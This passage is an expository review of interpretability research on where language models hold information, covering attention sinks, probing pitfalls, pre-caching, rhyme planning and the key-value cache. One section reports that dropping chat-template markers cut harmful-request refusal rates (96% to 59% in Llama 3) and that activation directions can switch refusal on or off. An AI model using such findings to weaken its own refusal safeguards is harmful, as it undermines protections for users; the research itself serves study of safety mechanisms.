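He and colleagues report one exception. They added a short description after each name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", and again stopped the prediction position from reading the name. The model gave substantially more correct answers, although most were still wrong. An incorrect description gave no improvement, and "a human" gave almost none. They conclude that a description can store the entity if it is correct and closely associated with that entity.

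A simpler explanation is that the model was guessing the name from the description. "Einstein" is a likely guess after "a physicist", but not after "an athlete" or "a human". He and colleagues argue that an indefinite description prevents this, because "a physicist" also fits Newton. But many of the names they use are among the most famous in their fields, so even a vague description could lead to the right one fairly often. Replacing the name with a placeholder and keeping the description would show how often the model guesses correctly.

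Earlier research found tokens that summarise the text before them. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names, as well as at emotional words. In *Label Words are Anchors*, published the same year, Wang and colleagues found that when a prompt contains labelled examples, label words such as "positive" gather information about the examples in early layers, and the final prediction draws on this information.

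These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues because they concern a different kind of content. Sentiment is a property of a whole passage, and no single word states it, so it is useful for a model to compute it once and store the result. A name already appears in the prompt in the exact form the answer needs, and the prediction position can attend to it there.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

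A prompt can also have two properties that the model encodes at different positions. In chat models, a template places the same marker tokens after every user instruction. The markers themselves carry no information about the request, but their states can, because they come after the instruction and can attend to all of it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the state at the last token of the instruction with the state at the last marker, which is the prediction position. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

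For each position and layer, they averaged the states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the state h of any new request by

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. In most prompts harmfulness and refusal go together, so the score can't show which of the two the state encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

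At the last token of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests mostly fell in the harmful group, and the refused harmless ones fell in the harmless group. At the last marker, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The pattern held in all three models, though in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in later layers. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, so the causal mask can't explain the difference.

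The markers also affect what the model does. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. It fell less in Llama 2 (from 100% to 85%) and in Qwen2 (from 98% to 81%), so refusal doesn't depend entirely on the markers.

Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for each position. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. To distinguish the two directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

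This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but weaker evidence about position, because the researchers added each direction at every token of the instruction. The main evidence that harmfulness is encoded at one token and refusal at another is how the states group.

### Attention sinks and the causal mask

A token with no content of its own can hold important information, as the template markers do. By contrast, the first token in the sequence holds no information about the rest of the prompt, yet attention heads give it a very large share of their attention.

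Such tokens are called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the task. The survey cites a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A common explanation is that the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

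The first token's state holds no information about later text because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself. Many models use a special beginning-of-sequence token there, so this column of the grid is identical for every prompt. If "The" comes first instead, the column is the same for every text that starts with "The". A head at "downtown" could give this position 90% of its attention without getting any information about the Space Needle from it.

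Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing, which they call an approximate no-op. What a position adds to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose that the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "le" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. Before the output matrix, their contributions have these lengths:

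first token: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

"le": 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The first token gets nine times as much attention as "le" but contributes less than a fifth as much. Barbero and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a head of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their plot, the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

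"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention to the first token protects against too much mixing. Each attention layer blends states from different positions, and in a deep model the states could become nearly alike. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the states at other positions much more when the beginning-of-sequence token was removed.

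That experiment is hard to interpret because removing the token also gives the model input unlike its training data. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the token always first, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the instability in Gemma could also come from this mismatch with training.

Predictions about other models provide better support. If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8B model give the first token an average attention weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Among small models that differed only in the length of their training texts, those trained on longer texts also formed more sinks.

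### Sinks that tag other tokens

Some sinks appear later in the sequence and vary with the prompt. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that these sinks do pass information to other tokens, through a process they call "catch, tag, and release". A group of tokens attends to the sink, which adds the same large component to each token's state. Later layers can then use this component as a tag to find the group.

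They prove that a small attention model can solve a simple task in this way. The task is to average the numbers that follow a separator. For the sequence

5, 2, separator, 4, 8

the answer is 6. Each token has a state of two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. The separator's number is 0. In the first layer, the 4 and the 8 attend almost entirely to the separator, which adds a very large value to their tag coordinate and leaves their numbers unchanged. The 5 and the 2 can't read the separator because it comes after them, so they get no tag. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all tagged tokens and averages their numbers.

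The largest activations in this model are the tags, which indicate that a token comes after the separator and contain no information about the token's number. A researcher who looked for the number 8 in the largest activation at its position would find the tag instead. A high attention weight can mislead in the same way, since the heaviest attention in the first layer goes to the separator, which has no number.

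Evidence from real models is more limited. In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found that tokens grouped by which of two sinks they had attended to, and they saw a similar grouping in much deeper layers. They also compared three methods of compressing the model by half. Worked examples in the prompt helped the model more when the compression method preserved the sinks than when it lost some of the sinks, as the other two methods did. The methods also differ in how they approximate the weights in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

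Under the no-op account, a sink turns a head off, so its value vector should be short, whereas under the tagging account the vector should be large along some direction and all the tagged tokens should receive it. One could therefore test the accounts separately for each head. Zhang and colleagues don't propose their account as an alternative for the first token, where they think the earlier explanations are probably right.

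### Writing content into the first token

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, turn the first token into a summary of the prompt. This might seem to contradict the argument from the causal mask, but their method works by breaking the mask. While the model processes the prompt, they let the first position attend to every token in one chosen layer. In that layer, the output of a head at position 1 changes from

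v(1) W to [ Σ over all j of w(1, j) v(j) ] W

All other positions keep the usual mask. From the next layer up, later tokens can get the new content from position 1 through the attention they already direct there. Below that point, the first token holds as little information as before.

To check that the summary in the first token's state was specific to its prompt, Zhu and colleagues compared that state with the average of the other tokens' states for each of 500 prompts. The best match was the average from the same prompt for up to 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. In the unmodified models, the first token's state hardly varied between prompts, as the mask requires.

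The added content also made the first token less of an attention sink. Its share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with the best alternative method in four vision-language models, and 3.6 and 1.4 points higher in two text models. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data.

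These gains suggest that models can benefit from a summary at the first position without further training. The gains could come from the summary itself or from the attention that moves back to the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues don't separate the two. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to expect a summary at that position in an ordinary model.

### How the choice of position changes what a probe finds

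Researchers often probe the last token of the input because its state can contain information from every earlier token. But the results on harmfulness show that a probe trained at the last marker to separate harmful from harmless requests can score well by detecting whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier work had often extracted a direction at this position and used it to represent harmfulness.

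Interpreting a feature by the text around it carries a similar risk. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labelling methods, which look at the passages where a feature is most active, may label a feature for the previous character's trait as one about the current character. For example, such a method might link a feature to Bob because it is active at his tokens, even though it represents a trait of Alice.

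The same information can also be stored at many positions, so a probe can find it easily at one position even though changing that position alone has no effect. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied prompts that demonstrate a task five times, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then give a new input. They used eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it, and naming its antonym, mostly with Llama 3.2 3B. Simple classifiers identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the demonstrations in all three layers reported, and with 62.5% to 83.3% accuracy at the first token of the new input.

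The classifier might have achieved its perfect score by recognising the kind of token at the end of each demonstration, without detecting any encoding of the task. That token belongs to the demonstration's output, and outputs such as "CAT", "10" and "positive" are easy to tell apart.

Cheng and Zhang then replaced the state at one of these two positions with an average state from another task. If the state determined the task, the model should have switched to the other one, but it never did at any of the 28 layers. They conclude that intervening on any single position fails. However, the reported tests cover only these two positions and not the prediction position, where replacing the top-layer state would necessarily affect the answer.

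By contrast, replacing the states at all the demonstration tokens in layer 8 could produce high rates of transfer between compatible tasks, such as naming capitals and repeating a word. That pair was tested most closely. When the new states came from prompts for the other task, the model performed that task in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the states at the output tokens gave 94%, and replacing only those at the input tokens gave 0%. Changing only the last demonstration also gave 0%, presumably because the other four still showed the original task. The importance of the output tokens fits the earlier finding about label words.

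The 96% is far above the average of 16.7% across all 56 pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer also depended on the form of the output. It failed between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a final full stop, so Cheng and Zhang suggest that the demonstrations encode a template for the output more than an abstract task. In one control, they shuffled the new states among the positions, and transfer for the capitals and repetition pair was still 55%, so much of the effect didn't depend on each state being in its proper place.

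They also added noise to individual positions to see which ones the model needed. Noise at the last demonstration token did not reduce accuracy in any layer, while noise at the first token of the new input cut accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14. That first token is part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have destroyed the word instead of the task. The result for the demonstration token is easier to interpret. A probe has perfect accuracy there, but the model does not need that token because four other demonstrations supply the same information.

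## Hidden states that anticipate later tokens

In the Space Needle prompt, training pushes the top-layer state at "le" towards predicting "is". The city helps little with that prediction, but enrichment still adds it at "le", three positions before it is needed to predict "Seattle". The same could happen at "in", where the next token is "downtown" but the state may already contain "Seattle", the token after that.

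The hidden state at position t may carry information about the tokens at t+2 and beyond. If it does, training may have favoured this information because it is useful at later positions, or because it helps predict the next token and also happens to be useful later.

### Reading later tokens from one state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a single hidden state of GPT-J reveals about later tokens. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" is used to predict "New", and the paper tests whether it also encodes "York".

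Their simplest method is a linear model, trained on 100,000 tokens separately for every layer and distance. One version directly scores every token in the vocabulary. Another predicts the top-layer state that GPT-J will compute at a later position, and GPT-J's output matrix then converts the predicted state into a token.

They also moved hidden states into unrelated texts. They ran GPT-J on a generic prompt, such as a polite request for more information about something, and replaced the last token's state with the state from "in" at the same layer. If GPT-J then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried the information, because nothing in the prompt suggests New York.

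A generic prompt may fail to reveal information that a hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues therefore trained a separate prompt for each layer, using ten adjustable vectors instead of words. They kept GPT-J's weights fixed and adjusted the vectors to bring the model's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its predictions in the original text.

The score is how often a method's top token matches GPT-J's own output. For the token at t+2, the learned prompt reached more than 48% in some layers. Its accuracy peaked at layer 14 of 28, where the results for short and long tokens average about 49% for the learned prompt, 25% for the linear models and 20% for a fixed prompt. A table of word-pair frequencies, which uses no hidden state, scored 20.1%. The linear models beat this baseline by only about five points, so the case for a rich encoding of later tokens depends on the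 learned prompt.

When Pal and colleagues test a transplanted state for "York", they also add "New" to the input of the altered run, so even the 48% doesn't measure what one state contains. GPT-J can often predict "York" from "New" without the transplant, and it should do so better than a table of word pairs. The learned prompt followed by "New", with no transplant, would be a fairer baseline.

The test also covers only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and such text is easier to predict than average. Accuracy for t+2 was 26% where the model gave its predicted next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where it gave a probability above 90%.

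The results by layer are harder to dismiss. The next token was easiest to read from the last layer, whereas the token at t+2 was easiest to read from the middle layers. Accuracy on named entities was slightly lower, at 44%, so the completion of long names doesn't fully explain the result. Some information about later tokens seems to be present in the middle layers, before the hidden state comes to represent mainly the next token.

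### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why hidden states anticipate later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it is irrelevant to predicting the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones useful at later positions, so the model doesn't need to compute anything extra for them.

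The two hypotheses differ in the training signal they require. Let L(j) be the loss at position j, where the model predicts the token at j+1, and let θ(i) be the model's weights as it uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but one can track their effect at each position separately.) Training then follows the gradient

gradient = Σ over i, and over j ≥ i, of ∂L(j) / ∂θ(i)

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i change the computation at one position to improve a later prediction, and only they can encourage pre-caching. If a model gives "Seattle" too low a probability after "downtown", these terms also change how the model computes the state at "le".

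Myopic training leaves out the terms with j > i. The model can still read earlier states and learn which of them to use, but errors at later positions no longer shape those states. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the myopia gap:

myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of an ordinary model

If the gap is close to zero, breadcrumbs are enough.

To show that transformers can learn to pre-cache, they built a task that a small model can hardly solve otherwise. At each position n, the model receives a random number x(n) and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right output is x(n). If it is on, the right output is

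y(n) = sin(10 x(n−1)) + sin(10 x(n−2)) + … + sin(10 x(n−10))

The value sin(10 x(n)) never helps at position n. But if the model computes it there, a later position can read ten finished values and add them up instead of computing ten sines at once.

Two-layer transformers with ordinary training computed the sine in advance. Linear probes detected it at position n after the first layer. With p = 0.3, the ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. With p = 0.01, any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still had a far lower loss than the myopic one (0.096 against 1.10).

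Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary model's states at past positions | 3.26 |
| No access to past positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to past positions improves the ordinary model by 2.05 and the myopic one by 1.93, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit. The third row shows how much performance the ordinary model loses at each position by preparing for later ones. A model that reads the same past states but is optimized only for its own next token does better by just 0.02. For a model of this size, then, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions get from earlier ones.

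However, when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

This trend is less certain than the GPT-2 result. The Pythia models were too large to train from scratch on the available data, so both versions started from checkpoints that had been trained in the ordinary way. A myopic version may do badly because it loses features from the checkpoint and has too little training time to replace them, and larger models may have more of these features to lose. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead preparation could help.

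### Where features that the next token doesn't need come from

Wu and colleagues compare whole models. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask the same question about individual features. They call a feature useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token could do without it. For the hidden state at one position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

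gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part of the gradient comes from the next-token loss and passes through a given hidden state. The pre-cached part also passes through that state but comes from losses at later positions. The shared part does not pass through the state, but it still affects it because the model uses the same weights at every position.

For the city encoded at "le", texts in which "Seattle" immediately follows the tower's name would contribute to the direct part, and texts like the example prompt would contribute to the pre-cached part. The shared part would include what the model learns at other positions. If an MLP learns at one of them to map a landmark to its city, it will do the same at "le", whether or not the city is useful there.

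To find out how a feature developed, Rofin and colleagues train a small model and fit a probe for the feature. They then repeat the training with the same random seed and data order. At every step, they measure how far each part of the update moves the feature towards its final value, and add up these contributions over the run.

They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. Earlier work had found that such models encode the state of the board. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so encoding them doesn't help predict the next token. The model encodes these squares less well than the others, but still better than chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's contribution.

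| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero for the squares that don't matter yet, as expected. Pre-caching contributes, but weight sharing appears to contribute more. A hidden state can therefore hold information that only later tokens need, even though its usefulness to those tokens is a minor reason it is there. Wu and colleagues' comparison can't detect this, because a myopic model still shares its weights across positions.

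Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The average loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is much larger than the 0.12 for the GPT-2 architecture, which is some evidence against the idea that small models hardly pre-cache. Part of the difference may come from where the two studies block the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' version, errors at later tokens can still adjust the matrices that turn past states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after these matrices, which also makes it harder for a model to learn to use its past states. The data and the models differ too, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

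Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations in the stories worked about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones, so these features didn't need pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature for how far into the original story a token was, a more global property of the text.

For a large model, repeating the training is too expensive. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead deleted one feature at a time at position t and compared the effects on later predictions:

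Q = (total change in the predictions for t+2 and later) / (change in the prediction for t+1)

If deleting a feature changed the prediction for the next token by 0.02 and the later predictions by 0.06 in total, Q would be 3. A high Q suggests that the feature is more pre-cached than direct, although Q describes the finished model, not its training history. Features for code and other formal text were especially common at both very high and very low values of Q.

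Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden states to tokens up to five places further ahead, much like the linear models in *Future Lens*. If pre-caching explained this anticipation, the maps should rely on features with a high Q. Instead, a feature's Q correlated negatively with how much the maps relied on it at every distance, so they relied more on features that also serve the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the evidence covers only what a linear map can read, and the results for GPT-J suggest that linear maps may miss a lot.

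### Predicting a word and steering the text towards it

A hidden state can encode a later word without affecting the words in between. The state at "in" might encode "Seattle" because "downtown Seattle" is a likely continuation, but the model might write "downtown" even without that encoding. The model is steering towards a word only if the anticipated word influences which tokens it chooses beforehand.

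*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into a forward and a backward stage. In the forward stage, the model forms a representation of the goal word, and in the backward stage, that representation affects the words leading up to the goal word. *Future Lens* and the linear maps for Gemma provide evidence only for some kind of forward stage. Testing for the backward stage requires changing the model's representation of the goal word and checking whether the words before it also change.

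Rhymed verse is a convenient test because the rhyme limits the choice of a line's last word well before the model reaches it. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The token after the newline is "His", so these features represent words that come several tokens later.

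The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" found in another poem. They did this at each position of the prompt in turn, and only the intervention at the newline affected the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time.

The interventions changed the rest of the line as well as its last word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to "green" from the start. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the transition before the last word to one that suited "habit". These changes are evidence that the encoded word steers the line, whereas the figures above could also be explained by a word stored at the newline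 and used only to choose the last word.

One of the examples for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The feature may therefore stand for the animal more than for the word.

The transcoder showed features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either it misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also points out that the study doesn't quantify the strength of its interventions. An injected feature could be much stronger than any that occurs naturally, in which case its effect would show more about how the state at the newline can influence the line than about how it normally does. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence of the state's normal influence because it removes a feature that the model had activated by itself.

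The study doesn't distinguish between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. If the planned word "rabbit" influences the choice of "His", then representing it helps predict the next token, so training could produce that representation without any signal from the end of the line.

### Replications and failures in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used similar tools to study open models of the Qwen3 family, looking at features for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. Adding to or subtracting from these features while the model ran, which is called steering, changed the second line's rhyme in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

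Finding such features is weak evidence of a plan by itself. The sound of "fright" is a property of the word, so the state at the end of the line could encode it without anticipating anything. Steering provides stronger evidence because it also changed the words before the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the altered words caused the new rhyme. They took the middle of a line that the model had written under steering and had the model finish it without steering. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. With steering on, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. The rhyme features thus influence both the middle of the line and its last word, but the middle has little effect on the last word. At the end of the line, the model seems to rely again on the first line.

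Jacopin tried to reproduce the newline result in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. The main prompts were poems that stop just before the last word. As in Claude, steering worked at a single position, but steering at the newlines had no effect. The position that worked was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the rhyme, except in one combination, where it was one token earlier.

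A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning. When Jacopin injected random features, they too usually had their greatest effect on their own words at the last token, where any feature acts most directly on the output. The effect was also tiny in most cases. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, with a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B.

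Claude had a whole line to write after the newline, so Jacopin ran a version in which the small models did too. The intervention was strong enough to make the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. But it never changed the rhyme at the end, about six words later, so at this size the state at the newline affected only the next token.

This kind of failure could come from choosing the wrong features. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, which favours features for writing a word immediately and would miss a plan encoded in some other way. The Anthropic researchers instead started from a finished line and traced which earlier features had contributed to its last word.

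His last experiment avoids this problem by not using a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were nearly identical except that their third lines ended on different rhymes. While the model wrote the fourth line of one poem, he replaced the entire state at the preceding newline, in every layer, with the state from the other poem. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines (less than 1%), compared with 4 without the replacement. He estimates that the experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4%.

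This is good evidence that the newline doesn't control the rhyme in these models. It doesn't rule out a plan at another position, because the replacement leaves the last word of the third line, just before the newline, unchanged. The model can still use that word's sound when it needs a rhyme. This would also fit the results for Qwen3, where the features that mattered were at the end of the first line.

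Jacopin describes the findings as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation. Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, since steering worked in the larger Qwen3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger than any model he tested. His models were also weak at rhyming. They never rhymed with a bare prompt, and reached 78% only when the prompt set up the pattern.

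### One more couplet, in a newer Claude model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, contains a further example of planning in verse. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reads hidden states with a method called the Jacobian lens, which improves on vocabulary projection by taking into account what later layers normally do to a state. For each layer l, the researchers compute

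J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, top) / ∂h(t, l)

over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. This matrix describes how a small change to a state in layer l affects the top-layer states at the same position and at later ones. The reading of a state is then

softmax( U norm( J(l) h(t, l) ) )

where U is the output matrix, as before, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks up words that the model is disposed to write at some later point as well as the next one.

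A separate experiment shows that a state can hold a word for later without making the model output it immediately. The researchers added the lens's direction for "lightning" to the states of a user message that told the model someone might have implanted a thought. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the word didn't appear earlier in its reply.

The couplet's first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the state's components along the directions for "fight" and "light", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

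Both words rhyme with "night", so swapping them kept the rhyme and changed only which word would complete it. The model must have represented a particular word, whereas sound alone could explain the results of the experiments with rhyme features in Qwen3. Because "coming" changed to "morning" before the model reached the last word, this is another case of steering.

It adds less evidence about position, because the researchers made the exchange at every token. The information that changed "coming" could have come from the start of the line or from the token immediately before that word. The main evidence that a planned word is encoded at one particular position is still the 2025 experiment at the newline.

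## The key-value cache as the place where a representation is held

If the hidden state at a newline encodes the word that will end the next line, later tokens can access that word only through the newline's keys and values, which the model stores in its key-value cache during generation. The cache may therefore be a more exact location than the hidden state for information that one position passes to another.

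### What the cache contains and what it omits

With the normalisation step that the earlier formulas left out, a head computes the key and value at position j and layer l from the state below and two learned matrices, here K and V:

k(j, l) = norm( h(j, l−1) ) K

v(j, l) = norm( h(j, l−1) ) V

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Hidden States Drift*, start from these equations to ask whether hidden states and the cache are really different signals. (GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to each result, and many newer models rotate the keys by an angle that depends on the position.)

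The keys and values cached at a position are computed from the hidden states there, so they can hold less information than those states but never more. In the earlier toy example, the state at "le" was (4, 1), where the 4 stood for the name "Needle" and the 1 for "Seattle". If V has the single column (0, 1) and we ignore normalisation, the head stores the value 1, which reflects only the city. A probe on the hidden state would find the name easily, but no later position could get it from that value. Probes on hidden states can therefore overestimate what information is available to later positions.

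Layer normalisation also removes some information from a state before the model computes its keys and values. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, shows that multiplying a state by any positive number, or adding the same constant to all its entries, leaves the normalised result practically unchanged. Doubling the state at "le" would therefore leave its keys and values practically the same.

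The largest omission from the cache is the state after the final layer. In GPT-2 XL, layer 48 computes its keys and values from the state after layer 47, and there is no layer 49 to do the same with the state after layer 48. During generation, the final state at "le" can therefore influence later steps only through the token generated from it.

### Counting the stored numbers

Whether the cache is larger or smaller than the states behind it depends on the model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, states of 768 numbers, and 12 heads whose keys and values have 64 numbers each. For every token, it stores

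2 × 12 × 64 × 12 = 18,432 numbers

and computes them from 12 states with 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers in total. The cache is twice as large as its source.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer caches 2,048 numbers per token, half as many as the 4,096 in the token's state. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which each of a layer's 32 heads has its own queries but groups of four heads share keys and values. Each layer therefore stores only eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers.

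| Per token in Llama 3.1 8B | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cached keys and values | 2 × 8 × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Hidden states they come from | 4,096 × 32 | 131,072 |

The second row includes the bottom state and leaves out the top one, which has no keys or values. The cache is half the size of the states it is computed from, so each layer must lose some information. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 sends at least 2,048 independent directions to zero. If the normalised states for two landmarks differed only along those directions in one layer, their cache entries in that layer would be identical.

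Information that one layer's key and value matrices leave out of the cache may still be cached at the next layer, because it normally stays in the residual stream and the next layer has different matrices. It fails to reach later positions only if every layer's matrices leave it out, or if it first appears in the top-layer state.

### Is the cache only a way to save time?

A natural objection is that the cache is an engineering convenience. If you deleted it after every token and recomputed it from the text and the weights, the model would give the same answers more slowly. On this view, the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the weights already determine everything, and the cache only stores intermediate results.

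Pakniyat's proof makes the objection precise. Let X(n) be all the keys and values after n tokens, and let w be the next token. Since w can't alter any earlier state, two functions, φ and η, suffice to continue:

X(n+1) = φ( X(n), w )

output scores = η( X(n), w )

Using the cache gives the same output scores as processing the whole text again. Pakniyat draws the opposite conclusion from the objector, because in control theory an internal state is whatever summarises the past well enough to determine the future, and the cache meets that definition. But given the weights, the text also meets it, and the text is far smaller. Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of past inputs but proves only that it is sufficient. His own model of text generation uses the text as its state.

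The objection would also rule out every other location in the grid, since one can recompute the hidden state at "le" from the text and the weights too. A model that runs without a cache still has to compute the same keys and values at every step. Caching only determines how long they stay in memory. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about their own experiment, concedes that providers can recompute the cache but adds that this makes no difference to the next token. The claim worth defending is that the keys and values at "le" hold the city, whether or not a server stores them.

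In some systems, the text and the weights alone don't determine the cache. A service that answers questions from a fixed set of documents can save time by preparing a cache for each document separately and joining the caches when a question arrives. Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow KV*, point out that the joined cache lacks any interaction between documents. For example, one document might describe the Space Needle and the next might begin "The tower is in Seattle". In a single pass, "tower" can attend to the earlier description, but in a separately prepared cache it can't, so its cache entries differ between the two cases.

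Teng and colleagues repair such caches by recomputing a selection of the entries with the full text in view. They score each document token j by the total attention it gets from the tokens of the question:

s(j) = Σ over question tokens i of w(i, j)

The tokens with the highest scores get new keys and values, and the rest keep their old ones. The resulting cache differs from both the one computed from the joined text and the ones computed from the separate documents.

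### Changing the cache while the text stays the same

Researchers can test whether the cache affects the output independently of the text by altering only the cache. If the output changes, the difference can't come from the text.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, did this to make small models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts that contain worked examples followed by a question. In one prompt of each pair, the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, while in the other they give only the answers. At the final token, they recorded the keys and values in every layer and averaged the differences between the two prompts:

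S(k) = average of [ k(with reasoning) − k(without) ]

S(v) = average of [ v(with reasoning) − v(without) ]

For a new question, the model first reads the prompt as usual. Then, at the corresponding position and in every layer, the researchers make one change:

k → k + c(k) S(k)

v → v + c(v) S(v)

The coefficients c(k) and c(v) set the strength of the alteration. A neutral token, such as a line break, follows the altered position so that the model reads the altered entry before generating any text.

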